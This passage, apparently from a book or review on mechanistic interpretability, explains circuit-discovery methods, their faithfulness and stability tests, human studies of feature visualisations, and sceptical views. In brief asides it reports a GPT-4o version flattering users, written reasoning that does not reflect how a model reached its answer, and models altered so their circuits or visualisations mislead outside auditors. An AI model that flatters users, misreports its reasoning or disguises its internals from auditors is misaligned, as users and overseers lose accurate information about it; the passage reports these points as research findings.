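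Even a known circuit can be hard to draw in a runnable form. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed to run InterpBench circuits edge by edge, but the benchmark's own evaluation keeps or removes whole nodes. For one task, the published graph corresponds to 30 edges. Running only those edges can lose contributions that the kept nodes normally make, so the researchers had to keep 587 edges to reproduce the benchmark's results. The 30-edge drawing may better summarise the intended algorithm, but the circuit's scores apply to the 587-edge version.

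If a method finds a circuit that was deliberately built into a network, it can identify the correct circuit, at least when the network is simple. It may do worse on a language model, where nobody designed the mechanism and several different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On 100 held-out prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, resampling from three further prompts each time. For one task, they counted correct answers instead. They call it misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the held-out prompts.

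They first made circuits by hand to rule out faults in a search method. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks, including the name task, and replaced anywhere from one part to 75% of the parts with parts from outside the circuit. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of circuits, depending on the task. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on a task about comparing years, and the circuits it ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

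They then compared circuits from four automatic methods. EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines this method. ACDC ablates edges one at a time, and Edge-SP trains a mask over edges.

| Method | Misranked with resampling | With mean ablation | With zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
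| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misrankings in the resampling column are less serious than they look. For each method, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair was on average only one or two points worse. With 100 prompts and three runs of each, one point is three answers out of 300, so a different set of prompts could have reversed many of these pairs. Some disagreement is also expected because a circuit can match the model's most likely answer more often but its other probabilities less closely. The mean and zero columns also compare a score under one kind of ablation with behaviour under another.

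Some reversals are too large to dismiss in this way. Among the hand-made circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling differed by at least five points. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem either. Three faithfulness measures all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between automatically found circuits, though the difference was at least five points in only 144 of these.

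Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation disturbs the parts that remain in the circuit, as when r loses the k it depends on. They selected 100 misranked pairs and gave both circuits in each pair some of the missing signals from the intact model. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of missing connections, often those leading into a single node. Trying up to 50 sets of signals per pair made success easier, but a set counted only if it also worked on the held-out prompts.

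The experiment is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings can affect which circuit looks better. It does not provide a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could never compute. The researchers also acknowledge that the held-out test measures behaviour, not mechanism.

### Checks beyond faithfulness

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small. After practising on 12 behaviours, the program found circuits for seven new ones. The faithfulness score is

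f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same distance with every edge cut. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. For choosing a pronoun that matches a name, the program kept 628 of roughly 32,000 edges and scored 0.997. A circuit for simple syllogisms needed 1,175 edges and scored 0.826.

A program trained to maximise a score may raise it without finding the mechanism, so Khadka added three checks. One of them, necessity, requires the behaviour to collapse when only the circuit is ablated. Across the seven behaviours, f fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the model depends on something in each circuit. But as with masks, a circuit could pass just because it contains a few edges that the whole model depends on.

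For a circuit to count as specific, random circuits of the same size must fail, and they all scored 0.00. This shows that not just any few hundred edges would do, though random edges are an easy baseline. A harder comparison used the same number of edges, chosen for having the highest EAP-IG scores. The program's circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of ten behaviours, including three from its training.

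The recovery check compares a circuit with the components that earlier researchers had identified. The circuits included all seven components for pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't come from the score that the program was trained on. However, the graph has only 158 nodes, so a circuit with 628 edges may include many of them anyway. The check also has no penalty for extra parts, so the complete graph would recover every published component.

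All three checks can therefore pass a circuit that is much too large. Even after extra training on the pronoun task, the program's circuit had 390 edges, while ACDC found one with 67 edges and a score of 0.94. The smaller circuit is far easier to follow, and the three checks don't reveal that most of the larger one might be unnecessary.

### Testing attribution graphs against the original model

The usual faithfulness test is a weak check on an attribution graph, because the local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction. Ameisen and colleagues instead tested whether changes inside the original model have the effects that the graph predicts.

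On 20 prompts, researchers ablated every feature in the circuit graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Pairs with a strong connection in the graph therefore tend to interact strongly in the model too.

The correlation doesn't test whether an arrow has the right sign, because the comparison used absolute values. It also leaves out any effect on where the model attends, because attention was frozen. Part of the agreement is almost guaranteed, since the edge weights already measure direct effects.

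A broader test compared how the same small change spread through the local replacement model and through the original. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the effect drifted slowly, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation causes this. The original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old values. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster. A larger transcoder can therefore account for more of a graph's inputs but predict the size of an intervention's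 effect less accurately.

Despite these results, many interventions on particular paths worked as expected, such as those on the acronym and addition graphs. Those experiments mostly tested whether a later feature or answer became weaker or stronger, which is easier to predict than the size of the change. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero changed the output too little, which they think happens because their features capture only part of each mechanism. When suppressing a box changes the answer in such an experiment, the result supports the direction of the arrow but doesn't test its thickness.

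## Whether the same method finds the same circuit again

A circuit diagram usually comes from one run of one method on one set of prompts. A second run may return different edges, and both circuits may still pass the same faithfulness test. A single diagram does not show the possible reasons for this difference.

Importance scores are estimated from a sample of prompts, so an edge with a score near the cut-off can be included with one sample and left out with another. Using more prompts reduces this sampling error. The circuit also depends on settings such as the replacement value for ablated edges and the number of edges to keep, and no amount of data removes their effect. The network may also contain several circuits that fit equally well, in which case even fixed settings and unlimited data don't settle the choice between them.

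Redundancy in a network can be mistaken for sampling error. If a network has two copies of a routine, A and B, with equal true scores, a method that keeps the higher-scoring copy may return A for one set of prompts and B for another. But a method that breaks ties by position in the network may return A every time, so finding the same circuit repeatedly doesn't prove that it is the only one.

### How far the edges overlap

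The usual measure of structural stability is the Jaccard index, which is the intersection over union from the mask comparisons, applied to the circuits' sets of edges E₁ and E₂:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Suppose one circuit has the edges a, b, c, d and e, and another has a, b, c, f and g. They share three of seven distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 3/7, or about 0.43, although each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. Functional stability, by contrast, concerns whether the circuits behave alike, whatever their edges.

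In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat circuit discovery as estimation from a sample of prompts. The method scores every edge on each prompt, combines the scores over all prompts, and applies a cut-off to get the circuit. When they measured the edges' effects exactly on each prompt in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the variation often exceeded the average.

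They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were choosing between two names, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. To vary the data, they bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new sets with replacement, which repeats some prompts and omits others. They also generated fresh prompts and paraphrased existing ones. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

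| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The error varied less than the edges did, with a standard deviation of 9% to 13% of its mean, so many of these circuits had about the same error despite their different edges. The low error for paraphrases may be partly due to the choice of tasks. The researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and on that task the output of circuits in one of the Llama models differed from the model's about 75% of the time.

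Changing the settings had a larger effect. The next table shows five of the seven configurations that Méloux and colleagues tried on the year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They compared each circuit with a median circuit, which was identical to the circuit in the first row. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Scoring method, way of combining prompts, replacement value | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
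|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, sum, altered prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 20% |
| EAP, sum, altered prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 20% |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, altered prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, median, altered prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 20% |

The circuit in the second row lies entirely inside the median circuit, so its Jaccard index of 0.57 is below 1 only because it has fewer edges. The last circuit has ten edges, which would limit its index to 10/28, or 0.36, even if all of them were in the median circuit, but only three are. Anyone who reports a low Jaccard index should therefore also give the circuit sizes.

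Results for the name task in the same model are harder to interpret because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is a reason to distrust the method for circuits this small, but not evidence that the model has several good circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They add that instability could mean there are several equally good circuits but does not prove it, because better estimates might remove some of the instability.

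### Searching for rivals on purpose

A more direct approach is to find one circuit and then search for another that avoids it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by training masks over the edges of GPT-2 small. After finding a circuit R, they added a penalty to the next search:

λ · (1/|E|) · Σ_(e in R) σ(l_e)

E is the set of all edges, l_e is the adjustable score of edge e, and σ converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. Reusing an edge from R therefore adds a penalty, but finding a replacement doesn't. The researchers set all edges outside the circuit to zero, a strict test that earlier circuits often fail.

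For the name task, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt, but the circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the index was between 0.05 and 0.11, and accuracy was at least 91%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task. They also argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads in the name circuit, which mostly matter after an ablation. This latter claim is less certain. The second circuit works in isolation, but deleting the first from GPT-2 lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain.

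Their repeated searches also suggest that the circuits share a common core. In 20 runs without the overlap penalty, the circuits had 20 edges in common out of 6,560 in total, while 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Starting from the edges that recurred even with the penalty, the researchers found a three-edge path that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) to the output.

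This tiny circuit probably works by a shortcut. The head receives no information through its query or key, so it has to attend equally to every token and can't single out the right name. But the wrong name occurs twice, and Wang and colleagues had classed this head, 10.7, among those that lower the scores of names. If it lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs, the right name ends up with the higher score.

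Removing any one of the three edges from the full model barely changed its accuracy, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits Chen and colleagues had already found lowered those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded these edges from new searches, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without the edges after separating the prompts by the order of the names, which they take as evidence that the core is not indispensable. But if the order is fixed, the answer is always the first name or always the second. A circuit can then succeed without detecting which name is repeated, so it may not be solving the original task.

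The training objective also affects how similar the circuits from different runs are. With the Edge Pruning method, the lowest Jaccard index between two runs was 0.06 when the circuit only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the rival circuits therefore seem to exist only because choosing the right name is such a weak requirement.

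### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can contain different edges but carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. In four conditions, the words came from different frequency bands in the training data. A fifth, the control, mixed words in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

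In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words also appeared between repeated runs within the same frequency band. Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for repeated runs within the same band.

Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that belonged to only one condition by adding them to the core shared by all five. These edges improved accuracy on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. Circuits from repeated runs also worked about equally well on one another's test data, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs.

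To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and output an answer from a memorised table after another. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

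Both teams agree that one run does not identify the only circuit for a task, but they differ over what to infer from low overlap. Chen and colleagues treat circuits with few common edges as distinct mechanisms, whereas Makou and colleagues require evidence that the circuits also behave differently. The experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they used different procedures and criteria. Chen and colleagues pushed their circuits to overlap less and required only that they produce the right name, while Makou and colleagues ran ACDC as usual and required its circuits to stay close to the model's full set of output probabilities.

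Makou and colleagues make a good case that rare words have no special circuit, but their case that all the circuits share one mechanism is weaker. In their control experiment, the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one has to fail on the other. But two mechanisms that produce the same answers in different ways would also pass the transfer test.

They also swapped the model's internal state at the final token between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. However, they report this result for late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. The state may already contain the answer by then, in which case the swap provides little evidence about the steps that produced it.

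Distinguishing two mechanisms requires prompts on which they would give different outputs. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary creates such a prompt for the name task, because both names then occur twice. A circuit that only counts names would be unable to distinguish them, but the full model still ranked the right name higher in about three-quarters of cases.

### What an average over prompts conceals

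Even with a fixed method, a circuit for a whole task may not describe any single prompt. Suppose a model uses edge a on half the prompts and edge b on the other half, each with an effect of 1 when used and 0 otherwise. It also uses edge c on every prompt, with an effect of 0.4. The average effect is then 0.5 each for a and b, and 0.4 for c. A method that keeps the top two edges includes both a and b, although the model never uses them on the same prompt, and leaves out c, the only edge the model uses on every prompt.

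In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads. For each head, it looks for the few directions in the residual stream that made the head attend to a particular token, and for the earlier components that wrote them. It removes these contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. Each edge in the resulting graph therefore identifies both a connection and the signal it carries.

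The researchers traced circuits for name prompts with both orders of the names and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by their Jaccard distance, 1 − J. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups by wording. Circuits for the same task can therefore group differently in different models, and a researcher can't always know in advance which prompts to keep separate.

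The two groups in GPT-2 share many components. Head 9.9, a name mover, appears in both but receives very different signals in each. If the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responds to it. If the right name comes first, this label can't apply, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. A diagram that shows only which heads are connected could hide this difference completely.

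These labels need some caution, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted strongly activating examples significantly better than random ones. But the grouping by name order doesn't depend on the labels, because Franco and colleagues computed it from the edges and directions alone. Another limitation is that ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

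### A guarantee from repeated deletion

If small changes to the data can alter a circuit, one remedy is to keep only the parts that remain despite such changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by running an existing method on many random subsets of the data. In their image experiments, they start with 50 photographs of one class and delete each with 60% probability. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.

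The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if the votes show, with 99.9% confidence, that its true inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, here 95%. It certifies a component as outside the circuit if the exclusion rate passes the same test. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from a simple count. Suppose a component appears in 95% of runs and someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs, that photograph would have been deleted anyway, so the result is the same. At most 40% of the votes can change, which leaves the component with at least 55%, still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are certain to stay the same, and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, if p is the deletion probability, the guarantee covers r additions, deletions or replacements as long as

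τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote stays unchanged, though they make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself is guaranteed to stay the same. After one replacement, a component's share of the votes could fall from 95% to 55%, and a new run with the same threshold would then abstain on it.

For a language task with 100 prompts, raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but each run then uses only one prompt on average. The method becomes close to a vote among circuits found for single prompts, and an edge that GPT-2 uses for only one order of names would have little chance of passing that vote.

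Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. In the image network ResNet-101, certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%. On three language tasks in GPT-2, both kinds reached 100%, but the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges. The largest gain in accuracy, from 60% to 94%, was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

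The circuits' scores on ImageNet-A are not directly comparable with the full network's 7%, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%. The results show that certified circuits retain the evidence for their class, but not that they distinguish it from other classes better than the full network does.

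For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many of those on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. The method could separate them because the wrist channels' place in the circuit depended on which photographs remained. If every photograph had shown a wrist, the wrist detectors could have been certified too, just as fingers and hands entered the tench graph. The guarantee applies only to one discovery method with fixed settings, so it doesn't protect against the differences in the year task.

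### Drawing recurrence and alternatives

Combining repeated runs in one diagram shows which edges recur. For the two five-edge circuits, the diagram could include all seven edges, with solid lines for the shared edges a, b and c and dashed lines for the other four. With more runs, each edge can be labelled with a count such as "83 of 100". If line thickness already shows effect size, the count is best shown separately, because a weak edge may recur every time and a strong one only occasionally.

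A drawing that combines the edges from all the runs shows a circuit that no single run returned. If the figure highlights the edges found in most runs, someone has to test that set separately to learn how well it works. Makou and colleagues recommend this kind of majority vote, and in their copying task it raised the accuracy of the shared core by about five percentage points.

Counts alone can't distinguish alternatives from noise. If edges A and B each appear in 50 of 100 runs, every run may have chosen exactly one of them, which would suggest that they are substitutes, or half the runs may have chosen both and half neither. The figure therefore also needs to show which edges occur together, or place typical circuits side by side. Franco and colleagues represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Unlike an average, this is a circuit that the method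 actually traced for some prompt.

In the copying task, separate diagrams for rare and common words without such counts would seem to show special wiring for each. A display with counts would mark 87% to 93% of the edges found for only one condition as "1 of 3", and 57% to 82% of those shared by all conditions as "3 of 3". A reader could then see that most of the apparent wiring for rare words did not reappear when the researchers ran the same search on new sequences of equally rare words.

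## What a circuit diagram justifies a reader in trusting

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion even from a diagram of a faithful circuit that recurs in every run. Trusting the diagram means believing that it describes how the network produced an output. Trusting the output means believing that it is correct, and trusting the system means expecting it to behave well on untested inputs. Trusting the diagram can reduce trust in the system. For example, a reader who believes the tench graph, which includes detectors for fingers and hands, has a reason to trust the network less, at least on photographs of tench in water.

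For a circuit diagram to justify trust in a system, the picture must match the computed circuit, the circuit must match the network, the reader must understand the picture, and the finding must hold for new inputs. If a reader is 90% confident in each of these premises, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Even if they all hold, the reader has learned only how one behaviour works. To trust the system, the reader must also believe that this is a good way to produce the behaviour and that no other part of the network will cause harm on some other input.

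Faithfulness and stability tests give evidence about how well a circuit matches the network. They involve no readers, so they can't show that anyone understands the diagram.

### Can people predict what a unit does?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of an image is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online participants and units from InceptionV1. For each question, they made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and placed a square on each, in one copy where it lowered the activation most and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

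Some participants saw nine feature visualisations of the unit for reference, while others saw different reference images or none. The researchers also scored simple rules that don't depend on the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants without reference images | 60% |
| Participants with feature visualisations | 67% |
| Participants with photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |
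| Rule: pick the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square covers the more uniform area | 63% |

Feature visualisations helped, but no more than photographs did. They raised scores from 60% to 67%, about a sixth of the way to a perfect score. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small gain, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

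Accuracy also varied greatly between units. A unit that apparently responds to yellow and black was easy for participants, but they did little better than chance on many others. The labels in one diagram may therefore differ widely in reliability, even though they all look equally certain.

The experiment was limited because a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of the image that matters, and because participants had no other evidence, such as the artificial curves and rotated photographs that Olah and colleagues used for curve detectors. But feature visualisations did no better on an easier task. In an earlier laboratory study, the same group asked people which of two different photographs excited a unit more, and reference photographs helped them more than feature visualisations did. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that comparison online and found the same result.

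Many diagrams draw a group of units as one node, so a reader also has to recognise what the members have in common. An experiment with 244 online workers tested this for neurons in an image model. Each question showed image patches for six neurons, and the workers selected those that belonged together, if any did. In most questions, five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 6.1% of the time when researchers had chosen the group by hand, and 11.8% of the time when software had formed it. When all six neurons were chosen at random, the rate of false inclusions was 30.6%.

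People can therefore recognise a coherent group fairly well, but they also find patterns among unrelated neurons. The workers judged only the pictures, so their answers don't show whether the neurons in a group work together in the network or whether a reader would understand an arrow between two groups.

### Readers of newer diagrams

As of October 2026, there appears to be no controlled study of how well people read attribution graphs. Patel and colleagues compared human and automatic groupings, but used language models as judges. Several closely related recent studies had human participants, but they concern single features or other kinds of display.

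In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people from outside the field rated whether they could interpret neurons and sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which was which. They rated the features more interpretable in every layer. These ratings measure whether people feel they understand a picture, and the same people might still do badly at predicting a feature's response to a new image.

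*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which people did make predictions. The 21 initial participants first worked out from five images what a feature responds to, then estimated its activation on others. The researchers used only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, because the two together took people 25 minutes on average. At that pace, checking all 55 nodes of the pruned acronym graph would take more than 11 hours, so most readers of a published diagram will accept its labels without checking them.

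An interactive tool can make such checks quicker. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring a language model's features and describes a user looking for features related to superheroes. The user tested one promising feature on new text, rather than relying on its label, and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

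A display of a model's internals can also raise trust without changing what people do. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (*Neural Transparency*, 2025) built one for people who write the instructions for their own chatbots. For each trait, such as empathy or toxicity, they computed the average difference between a language model's activations when it showed the trait and when it showed the opposite. They measured how far a user's instructions pushed the activations in that direction and drew the scores as a circular chart.

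Users misjudged the activations for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they clearly needed help. Compared with an ordinary chatbot interface, the chart significantly increased trust but did not change how people revised their instructions. Karny and colleagues count the added trust as a benefit. But trust is only useful if it rises for chatbots that behave well and falls for those that don't, and an overall increase doesn't show that. The chart contains no circuits, so a circuit diagram could have a different effect.

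### Do feature visualisations represent ordinary images?

Unrepresentative pictures on the nodes will mislead even a careful reader. An image optimised to excite a unit may do so through a different path in the network than a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Don't trust your eyes* for the output units of InceptionV1, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class.

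For every layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a feature visualisation of the same class. Similarity here is a rank correlation ρ, and the score puts the visualisation on a scale between the two kinds of photograph pair:

score = (ρ_visualisation − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

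Suppose that, in some layer, two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph have 0.1, and a cat photograph and the cat visualisation have 0.2. The score is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.25. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the actual scores were close to zero, so the activations for a cat visualisation were about as dissimilar to those for cat photographs as the activations for pizza photographs were. Similarity increased only in the last third.

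Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method. The correlation also covers every unit in a layer, so a few units that matter for cats could respond alike to both images without raising it much. Still, using feature visualisations to label a diagram's intermediate steps assumes that the network processes them and natural images along similar paths, and this test provides no evidence that it does.

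They also prove a limit that no better optimiser could remove. A feature visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest, but gives little information about its activation elsewhere. For example, two hypothetical units could respond to brightness x between 0 and 1 with activations x^10 and x^0.1. Both activations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so the units' visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5, the first unit's activation is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.93.

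If a reader knows only the images that activate a unit least and most, and the activation values for those two images, the safest prediction for any other image is the midpoint of the two values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units may usually be more predictable. The participants who saw visualisations also did better than those who saw none. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

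A reader who didn't train the model has a further reason for caution. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, found that someone can alter an image model to change its feature visualisations or circuits with little effect on its performance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisations.

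### From the examined prompts to new ones

An attribution graph traces one prompt, so predicting the model's behaviour on another prompt requires a further inference. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis and found the intermediate place for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. This is much better evidence of a general mechanism than the Dallas graph alone, although all 100 questions had the same two-step form.

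Even a perfect record on 100 prompts would not rule out failures on others. A mechanism that fails on 3% of prompts would get through a random sample of 100 without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. In a system that answers a million questions a day, 3% is 30,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, which they won't if someone is looking for inputs that break the system.

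A prediction about a new kind of input is a harder test. Researchers used the circuits for choosing between two names and for closing brackets to predict specific errors, which they then found in the full model. Someone who had misread the diagram would probably have predicted something else.

Lindsey and colleagues describe another confirmed reading, this one about grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", which makes the file the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", which makes the file the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B that track the ends of clauses and the subjects of sentences. Changing these features changed the model's continuation.

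Other graphs can be interpreted in more than one way. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the full rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know whether the models really combine several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule into pieces.

Diagrams have also helped people correct models, as with CLIP's vulnerability to misleading text and the image generator's red stop signs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that people could use its circuits to make an image classifier rely less on spurious correlations, such as the one between hands and a fish.

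A successful correction is good evidence that the diagram was useful, but weaker evidence that anyone understood it. For example, switching off the cluster labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful advice, but the label was probably wrong, and a user who trusted it would not expect the model to get worse at following other instructions.

### Is any of this useful in practice?

Some researchers doubt that studying a network's internals is worth the effort. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes the objections he often hears and replies to them. He works in the field and wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic.

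One objection is that the best models will be too complex to explain, because a faithful explanation grows with the model until nobody can use it. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't address the size of the explanation. The graph for the pronoun "her" had 150 parts in a model with only four layers.

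Another objection is that progress in AI has come from outside interpretability research. Potts replies that in 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting an image network to design a better one, and that the discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. He adds that years of studying attention have produced many other advances, even if much of that work was informal.

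Sceptics also cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human knowledge. Potts points out that findings about a network need not lead to hand-crafted designs. Researchers studying how transformers represent word order found methods that work on much longer texts, which more computing power alone would not have achieved.

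These examples make a convincing case for analysing networks, but a weaker one for circuit diagrams. Potts counts nearly any close study of a model's behaviour or learning as interpretability, and most of his examples did not depend on anyone reading a circuit, though induction heads come closest.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to do this. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.

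Lindsey and colleagues, who build attribution graphs, credit behavioural experiments with much of what researchers know about language models. Such experiments showed, for instance, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. But they argue that some questions are hard to settle from behaviour alone, such as whether a model plans ahead or only appears to. According to Birardi and Paulo, a 2026 study of rhyming by Hanna and Ameisen made this question testable by setting two conditions for planning: the model's features must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect which word it writes.

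## Comparisons with circuits and wiring diagrams of brains

Neuroscientists also trace behaviour to circuits, and they encountered many of the problems with circuit diagrams before interpretability researchers did. A neural circuit is a group of connected nerve cells that together perform a function, such as moving the eyes. A connectome is a map of all the connections between nerve cells in an animal or in one region of its brain. Like a mask, it does not show what its parts do.

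### What the lines stand for

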